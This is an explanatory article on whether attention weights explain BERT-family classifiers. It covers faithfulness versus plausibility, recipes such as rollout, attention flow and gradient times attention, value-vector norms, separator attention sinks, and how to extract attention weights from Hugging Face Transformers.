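# Attention weights as explanations of BERT-family models

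## How attention works in BERT and what would make it an explanation

BERT is a neural network for processing text that Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google presented in *BERT* (2018). BERT and later relatives such as TinyBERT, RoBERTa, XLM-R and DeBERTa take in a whole text at once and turn it into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Developers often use these BERT-family models as classifiers, for instance to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. The classifier returns a label and a probability, but no reason. Attention maps are a popular way to supply one. To make a map, software colours the words with the highest attention weights, which are numbers that BERT computes on the way to its answer.

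An attention map takes almost no effort to make. The conclusions it supports depend on what the weights do inside the network and what the viewer wants explained.

### From text to label

Developers build a BERT classifier in two stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict hidden words and whether one passage follows another, using about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. In fine-tuning, a developer adds a small output layer and continues training on labelled examples, which adjusts every number in the network. Fine-tuning the pre-trained model took Devlin and colleagues at most an hour on one of Google's machine-learning processors for each of their results.

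The finished classifier first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. It places a marker called the [CLS] token before the text and a separator token after it. For each token, the network looks up a vector, which has 768 entries in BERT-base, the standard size. It adds a second vector for the token's position and a third that marks which passage the token belongs to, since BERT also accepts pairs of texts.

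The vectors now pass through 12 layers of identical design, taken from the transformer architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Each layer first applies attention, which mixes content from the other positions into each token's vector, and then a feed-forward network, which transforms each vector separately. After each step, the layer adds the step's input and output together and rescales the sum. This addition, called a residual connection, carries a vector's earlier content forward alongside whatever attention contributes.

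The classification layer uses only the last layer's output vector at the [CLS] position. It multiplies this vector by a matrix with one row per label and converts the results into probabilities. For two labels, the matrix has 1,536 numbers, compared with 110 million in the rest of the network. The [CLS] token does not represent a word, so everything the classification layer receives about the text has reached that position through attention in one or more layers. This is a good reason to look at attention, but it does not determine which weights to look at.

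### One attention head, with numbers

Within a layer, attention runs as 12 parallel calculations called attention heads. Each head multiplies every token's vector by three matrices that it acquired in training, and so obtains a query, a key and a value for that token. In BERT-base each of these has 64 entries. Queries and keys determine the weights, and the value vector holds the content that the head passes on. For a receiving token *i* and a source token *j*, the attention weight α and the head's output *o* are

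$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})} \qquad o_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The dot product *q · k* multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and *d* is the number of entries in a key. Vaswani and colleagues divide the dot product by the square root of *d* because large dot products would otherwise make the gradients very small during training. The exponentials make every weight positive, and the denominator makes the weights of each receiving token sum to 1. The weights are therefore shares of a fixed total, so one token's weight can rise only if another's falls.

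The text "dull film" becomes four tokens. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses queries and keys with four entries, so the divisor is 2, and values with two entries. Suppose the [CLS] token's query is (2, 1, 0, 1).

| Source token | Key | q · k | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.072 | (1, 0) |
| dull | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.534 | (2, −1) |
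| film | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.197 | (0, 3) |
| separator | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.197 | (1, 1) |

The exponentials add up to about 13.83, and each weight is one exponential divided by that sum. The head's output for [CLS] is 0.072 × (1, 0) + 0.534 × (2, −1) + 0.197 × (0, 3) + 0.197 × (1, 1), or about (1.34, 0.25). An attention map of this head would colour "dull" strongly and "film" faintly, but it would not show the value vectors.

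These four weights are only the [CLS] row. The other three tokens have their own queries, so the head produces a four-by-four matrix of weights. The layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads end to end, multiplies the result by another trained matrix, and adds it to the input vector.

### 144 matrices for one text

BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 attention matrices for every text it processes. These contain 2,304 weights for the four tokens above and about 2.4 million for a text of 128 tokens. BERT-large has 24 layers of 16 heads and hence 384 matrices, as Vig points out in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019). Neither model averages its matrices or singles one out, so "the attention of the model" has no definite meaning until somebody chooses a layer, a head and a row, or a rule for combining them.

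BERT's attention heads differ a great deal, so what someone finds depends on which head they inspect. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran 1,000 stretches of Wikipedia through BERT-base. Four heads put more than half of their weight, on average, on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one. Others typically put no more than a tenth of their weight on any single word. One head in the eighth layer linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy. Yet the best single head for grammatical relations overall reached only 34.5%, against 26.3% for a rule that always picks the next word to the right.

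Attention weights are also harder to interpret in deeper layers. In the first layer, a weight applies to the vector of a particular token. By the twelfth, the vector at the position of "film" may hold a good deal of information about "dull". Bastings and Filippova point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) that attention weights describe one point in the computation, and that the vectors at that point may already contain information from other words.

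### How attention came to be read as an explanation

The practice of reading attention weights as explanations began in machine translation. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) built a network that computed a set of weights over the words of an English sentence for each French word it produced. They printed the weights as a grid of grey squares, with brighter squares for larger weights. When the network translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the brightest squares were at "Area", then "Economic", then "European". They wrote that the grids showed which source positions "were considered more important" for each output word. A bilingual reader could roughly check this interpretation, because they would know which French word translates which English one.

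Researchers then interpreted attention the same way in tasks with no such check. *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015), a paper on image captioning, lists the ability to visualise what the model "sees" as an advantage of attention. In *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015) trained a network to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and presented its attention weights as showing that it reasoned over pairs of words and phrases. They also warned early on that such interpretations "have to be taken with care", because their network had a second route to the answer that bypassed attention. BERT's residual connections provide a similar bypass.

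Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, described attention as an important way to explain neural models, "at least for tasks with an alignment modeled between inputs and outputs", such as translation. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, quoted the sentence as the common view of the field but left out this qualification. By then, researchers were also using attention to explain text classification, which has a single label and no output words to align. For example, *"Attention" for Detecting Unreliable News in the Information Age* (2017) used a network that weights the words in each sentence and the sentences in each document, and praised the weights for giving insight into decisions that other methods leave in a black box.

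Transformers have many attention heads, which created a need for tools to view them. Vaswani and colleagues had mentioned as a "side benefit" that their design "could yield more interpretable models". In April 2019 Vig released a visualization tool with the paper *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*. The tool draws a line from each token to the tokens it takes content from, with thicker lines for larger weights, and can show all heads as a page of thumbnails. Vig wrote in the paper that attention can help interpret a model's decisions. By June, in a second paper on the tool, Vig conceded that attention's value in explaining individual predictions "may be limited", citing Jain and Wallace, who had disputed this use of attention in February.

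Clark and colleagues, also in June 2019, called attention "naturally interpretable" because a weight has a clear meaning, which is how much a word counts in computing the next vector for the current word. That is correct, but many readers take a sentence coloured by attention weights to show much more. This broader reading has survived the dispute. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, describe each weight as "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is". Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, finds "importance" in this use abstract and ill-defined. The broader reading may appeal to people partly because of how attention maps look. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, observe that the maps resemble the way people read.

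### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which researchers usually measure as agreement with the reasons a person would give.

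One of their examples fits attention maps closely. In it, a system colours random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People will trust the correct answers more, because those maps look better, and the wrong answers less, so they will make better decisions with the system than without it. The maps on the correct answers are plausible, but none of the maps reflects anything the classifier did.

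User satisfaction and better user performance are therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out asking people to grade faithfulness, since anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They make no exception for attention because it is part of the network, and treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim to verify like any other. But they think a strict yes-or-no standard is too demanding, because every explanation simplifies and some counterexample will always turn up. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input.

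How much faithfulness matters depends on who uses the explanation. Bastings and Filippova note that papers on attention rarely name their intended user, who is usually a developer trying to understand or repair a model. For a developer, a plausible but unfaithful attention map is worse than none. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model made the prediction.

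### Three claims behind one highlight

Suppose the classifier labels "dull film" as negative and the attention map highlights "dull". A viewer may interpret the highlight in three ways, each of which needs different evidence.

**The word received weight.** In a particular head and layer, the attention weight from [CLS] to "dull" was 0.534. Anyone can read this number from the attention matrix, so the claim needs no test, provided the map is labeled with the head, layer and row.

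Saying that the word "dull" caused a negative prediction means that the model would have given the negative label a lower probability if the word had been removed or replaced. An attention matrix doesn't contain that information. To get it, someone has to change the input or the network and observe the output. Jain and Wallace show how easily people skip this step. In one of their examples, the attention map of a negative film review highlights the word "waste", and they remark that it is tempting to conclude that "waste" is largely responsible for the prediction.

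**The model reasoned this way.** This claim is about a process. Suppose a model labels "not a dull film" negative, and "dull" is highlighted. The model may have failed to account for the negation. It may also have combined "not" with "dull", got a mildly positive result, and reached the negative label because of an association with "film". The highlight is the same in both cases. One number per word cannot express how words combine, which is why Bastings and Filippova call even good word scores explanations "only in a very narrow sense". Evidence that "dull" caused the prediction would not show which process the model used.

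### Other ways to score words

Studies of attention often compare it with methods designed to score words. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) surveys these methods. The following come up most often.

| Method | How a word gets its score |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Remove the word, run the model again and record how far the output moves. |
| Gradients | Measure how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in the word's input vector. |
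| Integrated gradients | Average the gradients at many steps between a neutral baseline input and the real one, then multiply by the difference between the two. |
| LIME | Make many altered copies of the text, record the model's outputs and fit a simple model to them; its coefficients are the scores. |
| SHAP | Average the change a word makes when it joins different subsets of the other words, with weights from game theory. |
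| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Start with the output score and divide it among the inputs of each layer in turn, back to the tokens. |

The plain gradient is easy to confuse with the gradient multiplied by the input. In a toy model whose output is 3*a* + *b*, with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 2, the plain gradients are 3 and 1, so the output is more sensitive to *a*. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 0.3 and 2, so *b* contributed more to this output. Bastings and Filippova reserve the word "saliency" for the second quantity. Integrated gradients refine it for cases where the model's confidence is so high that the plain gradient is almost zero.

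Most of these methods follow the whole path from the input words to the output, while an attention weight covers only one step of it. Bastings and Filippova therefore ask why anyone would use attention to find out which words mattered, especially when researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients. They consider convenience a weak reason, since computing a gradient takes one extra pass through the network and about one line of code.

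The alternatives also have faults. A text with a word missing may look unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may change the output. Integrated gradients depend on a baseline that nobody knows how to choose well. The number of subsets in SHAP grows exponentially with text length, so in practice software can only estimate the scores. Jain and Wallace, who compared attention with gradients and leave-one-out, say that neither of those methods is sufficient for interpreting a model. Disagreement with one of these methods is therefore evidence against an attention map, but it isn't conclusive.

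### Rank correlation

Attention weights and gradients have different units, so researchers usually compare how two methods rank the words. A rank correlation measures how well the rankings agree, from 1 for the same order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for the reverse order.

Jain and Wallace use Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that compares the order of words in pairs. Suppose that for "a truly dull film" attention ranks the words dull, film, truly, a, while leave-one-out ranks them dull, truly, film, a. The two methods agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, "film" and "truly", so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Spearman's rho, the other common rank correlation, uses the squared differences between ranks and gives 0.8 for the same two lists, so values of tau and rho are not interchangeable.

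Kendall's tau ignores the size of the scores, so a word that dominates a prediction counts no more than one that barely ranks first. It also weights every pair of words equally, so in a long review the order of a hundred irrelevant words can outweigh the order of the three that matter. Jain and Wallace found that on long documents even weak correlations were consistently statistically significant, which means only that the correlation is unlikely to be zero. Two attention maps can also have a high tau when both highlight words that had no effect on the prediction, because tau measures only how well the two rankings agree.

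## Turning BERT's attention into one score per word

BERT-base produces 144 attention matrices for a text, but an attention map shows one number per word. To make the map, someone has to choose a layer, one or more heads and a receiving token, and decide how to handle separators, word pieces and scale. These choices can change which words score highest.

In the formulas below, $A^{(l,h)}_{ij}$ is the attention weight that receiving token *i* gives to source token *j* in head *h* of layer *l*. The model has *L* layers with *H* heads each, and $s_j$ is the score of token *j*.

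### Layer, heads and receiving token

The last layer is an obvious place to take attention weights from because its output goes directly to the classification layer, but its weights apply to vectors that already mix content from many words. First-layer weights avoid this problem, but BERT-base has eleven more layers after the first.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how much the choice of layer matters. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They then replaced each token in turn with an unknown-word marker and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Across 2,000 sentences, the mean Spearman correlation between these changes and the attention weights of the [CLS] token was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. This shows that attention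 can track a word's effect in one layer and not in another layer of the same model. Their model was much smaller than BERT, so the result doesn't establish that the first layer is the right choice for BERT.

Averaging attention over all the layers avoids having to choose one, but it treats every layer as equally important and assumes that the vector at a word's position still represents that word in every layer.

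Most methods also average the heads, so the user doesn't have to justify picking one. However, averaging can hide a strong focus in a single head. If one head puts 0.9 of its weight on "dull" and the other eleven put 0.02 on it, the mean is only 0.09. Using a single head makes sense when earlier research has established what it does, as Clark and colleagues did for the head that links objects to verbs. But someone who searches 144 heads for one that highlights "dull" will probably find one, so they should choose the head before looking at the attention map.

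There is a strong argument for using [CLS] as the receiving token, at least in the last layer of a standard BERT classifier. The classification layer reads only the [CLS] vector, so the weights in the other tokens' rows of that layer have no effect on the label. An average over all receiving tokens would consist almost entirely of those weights. In earlier layers the other tokens' rows matter, because [CLS] may later receive information that those tokens have gathered.

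With the heads averaged, the last-layer [CLS] recipe and the average over layers are

$$s_j^{\text{last}} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h} A^{(L,h)}_{\text{CLS},j} \qquad s_j^{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l}\sum_{h} A^{(l,h)}_{\text{CLS},j}$$

*A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses three recipes on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, the simplest of which is the last-layer recipe. Its formula for that recipe does not mention heads, so readers have to guess that the weights are averaged across them.

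### Separators, word pieces and scale

The [CLS] and separator tokens receive attention but are not words of the text. Most viewers would not want them on the map, especially since they often get some of the largest weights. However, removing them hides how much of the attention went to words. In the example from the previous section, the weights from [CLS] were 0.534 on "dull", 0.197 on "film" and the rest on [CLS] itself and the separator. Without those two tokens, the rescaled weights are 0.73 for "dull" and 0.27 for "film". The map would look the same if nearly all the weight had been on the separator and only a hundredth on the words, split in the same proportion.

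Punctuation needs more care, since an exclamation mark can be evidence of sentiment. Methods that combine several layers must keep all tokens until the end, because information from a word can pass through a separator or a comma on its way to [CLS].

BERT splits rare words into pieces, and each piece has its own weight. Suppose "unwatchable" becomes three pieces with weights 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03, and "film" has 0.12. Adding the pieces gives 0.18 and puts "unwatchable" first, while taking their mean (0.06) or maximum (0.10) puts "film" first. Adding makes sense because the weights are shares of a total, but it favours words that BERT happens to split. Clark and colleagues added the weights going to a word's pieces and averaged the weights coming from them, so that the weights from each word still summed to 1.

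Finally, raw weights are small. In a text of 128 tokens they average less than 0.008, so using them directly as colour strengths would leave the page almost blank. Min–max scaling fixes this by setting the smallest score to 0 and the largest to 1. It also gives every text one fully coloured word, even if the weights are nearly equal. Scaling does not change how the words rank, so rank correlations are unaffected, but it changes the result of any test that uses the size of the scores.

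### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema designed two recipes that trace attention in later layers back to the input tokens. Both start with the mean over heads, a matrix *W* for each layer, and both allow for the residual connection. If attention passed vectors on unchanged, the vectors *V* after a layer would be its input plus the attention-weighted mixture:

$$V_{l} = V_{l-1} + W_l V_{l-1} = (W_l + I)\,V_{l-1}$$

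Here *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each row of *W* + *I* sums to 2, so they halve it to get shares again:

$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I$$

**Attention rollout** multiplies these matrices. The vectors after the first layer are $A_1V_0$, those after the second are $A_2A_1V_0$, and so on, which gives

$$R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_2 A_1 \qquad s_j^{\text{rollout}} = R_{\text{CLS},j}$$

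This is the same as following every path from [CLS] in the last layer down to an input token, multiplying the shares along each path, and adding up the products.

In the rollout product, later layers belong on the left, as in Abnar and Zuidema's formula. Chen and colleagues print the product with the first layer on the left, although their matrices also have receiving tokens in the rows. The order can change the result of a matrix product, so if their code follows the printed formula, their rollout scores start from the first-layer attention of [CLS] and end with the last-layer attention of other tokens, a route that information cannot take through the network.

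Rollout's central assumption is that attention and the residual path contribute equally in each layer. In BERT, the value vectors and the matrix that follows them may enlarge or shrink attention's contribution, so the true proportion can differ between layers and tokens. The equal split also compounds, so after 12 layers the path that stays on the residual connection throughout has a share of 0.5¹², or about 0.02%. If the residual path instead carried nearly everything in each layer, rollout would rank the words, excluding [CLS], almost exactly as the plain average over layers does. Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, add that rollout leaves out value vectors, feed-forward networks and normalisation (the rescaling step after each addition).

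**Attention flow** treats the same matrices as a network of pipes, in which each share is the capacity of one pipe. The score of an input token is the largest amount that could flow between it and [CLS] in the last layer:

$$s_j^{\text{flow}} = \max_{f} \sum_i f(\text{CLS}_L, i_{L-1})$$

The flow *f* along each pipe must be between zero and the pipe's capacity, and the flow into each node between the two ends must equal the flow out. A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. The calculation runs separately for each input token, so the scores do not sum to 1. Flow measures how much could have passed through the network, while rollout assumes that each pipe passed exactly the share given by its attention weight.

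Flow also takes a lot of computation. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by four for rollout and by 16 for flow. For this reason, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) left flow out of their experiments in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*.

On the verb task, rollout and flow both did much better than last-layer attention. The correlation with the effect of replacing tokens rose from 0.29 to 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow, and the correlation with gradients rose from 0.46 to 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema also tested a model closer to those people usually explain, a small BERT relative called DistilBERT, fine-tuned to classify sentiment. The gains there were small. On 100 texts, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for last-layer attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. They attribute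 the limits of both methods to "many simplifying assumptions" and advise caution in interpreting the scores.

### Gradient times attention

The recipes so far use only attention weights, so they give the same map whichever label one asks about. Gradient times attention includes the label. Let *y* be the model's score for a label before conversion to a probability. The recipe runs the model forwards to get *y* and the weights, runs it backwards to find how strongly *y* reacts to a tiny change in each weight, and multiplies the two:

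$$s_j^{\text{grad}} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h A^{(L,h)}_{\text{CLS},j}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^{(L,h)}_{\text{CLS},j}}$$

Since a head's output *o* is the weighted sum of the value vectors, the gradient with respect to one weight is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial \alpha_j} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial o}\cdot v_j$$

A token with a large weight gets a score near zero if its value vector does not affect *y*. The score is negative when the token's contribution counts against the label.

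The order of multiplying and averaging also matters. Suppose two heads give "dull" weights of 0.6 and 0.2, with gradients of −1 and 1. Multiplying within each head and then averaging gives −0.2, while averaging the weights and gradients first gives 0.4 × 0 = 0. Chen and colleagues print the formula without a head index, but they say the product reduces the influence of heads that have large weights but no effect, which requires multiplying within each head.

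This method assumes that the effect of a tiny change in a weight predicts the effect of the whole weight. It also varies each weight alone, although in the network one weight can rise only if others fall. When it uses only the last layer, it also has the problem of mixed vectors. Mersha and Kalita compute attention gradients in every layer and combine them with integrated gradients rather than relying on attention itself.

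### Two layers, three tokens

A small example shows how the recipes can disagree. The text is [CLS], "dull", "film", and the model has two layers with one head each. These are the attention weights, with receiving tokens in the rows:

| | Layer 1: [CLS] | dull | film | Layer 2: [CLS] | dull | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **[CLS]** | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| **dull** | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
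| **film** | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Last-layer [CLS] attention is simply the first row of layer 2, which puts "film" (0.5) ahead of "dull" (0.3).

For rollout, halve the weights and add 0.5 on the diagonal. The [CLS] row of layer 2 becomes (0.6, 0.15, 0.25), and the three rows of layer 1 become (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). The scores are then

- "dull": 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.375
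- "film": 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.225

Rollout puts "dull" first. In layer 2, [CLS] takes most from the position of "film", but that position already holds content from "dull".

For flow, replace each product with the smaller of its two numbers. "Dull" gets 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.70.

| Recipe | dull | film | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer [CLS] | 0.30 | 0.50 | film |
| Average over layers | 0.45 | 0.35 | dull |
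| Rollout | 0.375 | 0.225 | dull |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.45 | dull |
| Rollout multiplied in the wrong order | 0.28 | 0.32 | film |

Gradient times attention multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. If the gradients were 2 for "dull" and −1 for "film", the last-layer weights would give scores of 0.6 and −0.5, so "film" would count as evidence against the label. All of these maps describe the same model processing the same text, and none of the calculations shows which word the prediction depended on.

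### The unspecified recipe behind the 2025 scores

Two 2025 papers rated attention maps unusually highly: Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models* and Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues' *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI*. Both tested explanation methods on five BERT-family models, and both call explanation by attention map "attention mechanism visualisation" (AMV). They report identical AMV scores, including 0.9999 for consistency throughout and robustness scores as low as 0.0014, where lower means more stable.

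Both papers describe AMV only in general terms, as a technique that uses attention weights to show which input features were influential. Neither specifies the layer, heads or receiving token used to compute the map, or how separators, word pieces and scale were handled.

The works they cite do not settle how AMV is defined. Both papers cite one on spaCy 2, a general software library for language processing. The first also cites two methods that differ considerably from a map of raw attention. One, by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, combines layer-wise relevance propagation with gradients and makes a separate map for each label. The other, by Ali and colleagues, also builds on relevance propagation. Both papers contain a formula that averages attention over layers, but they use it as the standard of comparison in the consistency score, not as a definition of AMV. They call the result a vector, although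 an average of attention matrices is a matrix, and they do not mention heads.

This limits what we can conclude from the scores. The robustness score is a mean change in word scores, so dividing every word score by ten would make a method look ten times more stable. Unscaled attention weights on a long review are tiny, and min–max scaling would make them much larger. The consistency score is even harder to interpret. A score of 0.9999 is close to what one gets by comparing a quantity with itself if AMV uses the same layer average as the yardstick, but it would be surprising if AMV uses another recipe. Neither score can safely be applied to last-layer [CLS] attention or rollout, because the papers do not establish that they tested those recipes.

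Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients always depend on mathematical choices, and that authors should report the assumptions behind a heatmap along with it. Readers of an attention map likewise need to know the layer, the heads, the receiving token, the scaling, and how separators and word pieces were handled. If the scores come from rollout, they also need the residual share.

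### Getting the weights out of the software

Many developers run BERT-family models with Hugging Face's Transformers library. Turning on the `output_attentions` setting should make the library return the attention weights as one array per layer, with one matrix per head, but current versions may return no weights.

The reason is speed. The basic method stores the full attention matrix in memory, and faster methods rearrange the calculation to avoid this. *Attention backends*, in Hugging Face's documentation for version 5.12.0, lists one of the faster methods, SDPA (scaled dot-product attention), as the default. SDPA calls a function from PyTorch, the underlying software. PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.scaled dot product attention*, the manual page for version 2.2, lists the attention output as the function's only return value. The SDPA route in the Transformers code therefore returns an empty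 value in place of the weights and logs a warning that it does not support `output_attentions`.

Older instructions can be misleading. When developers added SDPA to BERT, the documentation in *Add support for sdpa* described an automatic switch back to the slower method whenever a user asked for weights. Loading the model with `attn_implementation="eager"` is safer because it requests the slower method explicitly. Hugging Face states that all the implementations perform the same computation, so the weights also describe the model as it runs in its faster form, apart from rounding.

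Newer models raise a different problem. ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT, has 22 layers of 12 heads and accepts up to 8,192 tokens, so the full set of matrices for a text of that length would hold about 17.7 billion weights. The model also alternates between global attention, in which every token can attend to every other, and local attention, which is limited to a window of nearby tokens. In the Hugging Face settings for ModernBERT-base, one layer in three is global, and the rest are local with a window of 128 tokens.

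According to Hugging Face's *ModernBERT*, the [CLS] token in local layers does not attend to all tokens of a long text. In those layers, [CLS] gives a word far from the start a weight of exactly zero, however much the word matters to the prediction. Averaging over layers therefore favours the opening of the text. Rollout is less biased because it multiplies the attention matrices, which tracks how content can move from one window to the next and reach [CLS] through a global layer.

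The [CLS] row may be the wrong one to read for a ModernBERT classifier, which can use either the [CLS] vector or the average of all tokens' final vectors. The library's default is [CLS], but the ModernBERT-base settings specify the average. With that setting, the last-layer [CLS] row of a 500-token text describes only one of the 500 vectors that the classifier averages, so a rollout map should use the mean of all the rows of *R*.

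## Why a large weight can mean a small influence

A source token's influence on a head's output depends on its value vector as well as its weight, but most attention maps show only the weight. The weights are also hard to interpret because the layers mix the content of different words and because, in longer texts, many sets of weights would give the same output.

### The length of the value vector

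Suppose the [CLS] token's attention weights in one head are 0.8 on the separator, 0.1 each on "dull" and "film", and almost 0 on itself, and that each value vector has two entries. A vector's length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

| Source token | Weight | Value vector | Length | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| separator | 0.8 | (0.06, −0.08) | 0.1 | 0.08 |
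| dull | 0.1 | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.50 |
| film | 0.1 | (−1, 0) | 1 | 0.10 |

The separator has eight times the weight of "dull" but adds less than a sixth as much to the output. Even "film" adds slightly more than the separator.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed the last column as a better measure than the weight alone:

$$\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\| = \alpha_{ij}\,\|f(x_j)\| \qquad f(x_j) = (x_j W^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

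Here $x_j$ is the vector at position *j* as it enters the layer. $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn it into a value vector, and $W^O$ is this head's part of the matrix that BERT applies after joining the heads' outputs. The measure includes $W^O$ because that matrix can also stretch or shrink a vector.

"Attention Is Not Only a Weight" measured the lengths of the vectors that attention weights multiply, using pre-trained BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages. Within a head, the standard deviation of these lengths averaged 22% of their mean. This variation would mostly reorder tokens whose weights were already close. The problem is bigger in the most variable head, where lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so the same weight could mean a thirteenfold difference in what a token added.

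Rarer words also had longer value vectors (a Spearman correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length across the vocabulary), while attention weights had almost no relation to frequency (0.06). Without punctuation and special tokens, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words mainly through their value vectors, and an attention map doesn't show most of that reduction. The map can colour "the" as strongly as "dull" even when "the" added much less.

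Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the norm-based measure against a reference set of word pairs. They used attention in a German–English translation system to work out which words translate each other, and the norm-based measure came closer to the reference pairs than attention weights did.

### Attention on separators

The heavy weight on the separator in the example is typical of BERT. Clark and colleagues found that more than half of BERT-base's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to separators. Each of their texts had two separators in about 128 tokens, so the separators would have received about 1/64 of the attention if it were spread evenly.

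Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to a separator works as a "no-op", a computing term for an instruction that does nothing. Weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to add still has to put its weight somewhere. In the head that links direct objects to their verbs, for instance, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. Another possible explanation is that separators collect a summary of the passage for other tokens to read. Separators would then have to take content from the whole passage, but Clark and colleagues found that in the heads concerned, they put more than 90% of their weight on themselves and each other.

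A further check measured how much the error in predicting hidden words changes when each attention weight is changed slightly. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to separator tokens becomes high, slightly changing the weights on those tokens has very little effect on the error.

A head can put a large weight on a token and still take little from it if the token's vector is short. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the larger the weight on a separator, the shorter its vector tended to be, with a Spearman correlation of −0.69. The correlation was weaker for [CLS] (−0.34), periods and commas (−0.25), and all other tokens (−0.06). When a head adds almost nothing, the residual connection carries the receiving token's earlier vector forward nearly unchanged.

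Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, found the same behaviour in a BERT-base model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One head often put almost all its weight on separators, periods and commas, whose value vectors were small. In other examples, it also put some weight on other tokens, which produced a partial update.

Bondarenko and colleagues also tested the no-op explanation by changing the attention formula. The standard formula never gives a weight of exactly zero. A head can only get close to zero by making some dot products very large, which leads to extreme values elsewhere in the network. When they pre-trained BERT-base with a modified formula that allows exact zeros, the largest of these extreme values fell from about 735 to 20 in their best setting, and the model became slightly better at predicting hidden words. This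 is good evidence that heads use separators as a workaround for the lack of exact zeros.

An attention sink is a token that attracts heavy attention regardless of its meaning. *What are you sinking?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2025) credits Xiao and colleagues with identifying the pattern in 2023, in models whose first token receives 30–40% of the attention. By the paper's own measure, sink concentration in BERT-base rises from 32% in the first layer to 77% in the last. In XLM-R-large, it starts at 28%, peaks at 85% and ends at 44%.

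Researchers do not fully agree on what sinks do. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, connects BERT's sinks with the no-op explanation. Ruscio and colleagues think sinks are fixed reference points that help a model keep its vectors in a common coordinate system. They find that the main reference point in BERT and XLM-R shifts from the start token in early layers to the end token in deeper ones. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) argues that different architectures must produce sinks in different ways, which is a reason not to assume that findings about one model hold for another. Under any of these accounts, a large weight on a separator is not evidence that the separator mattered to the label.

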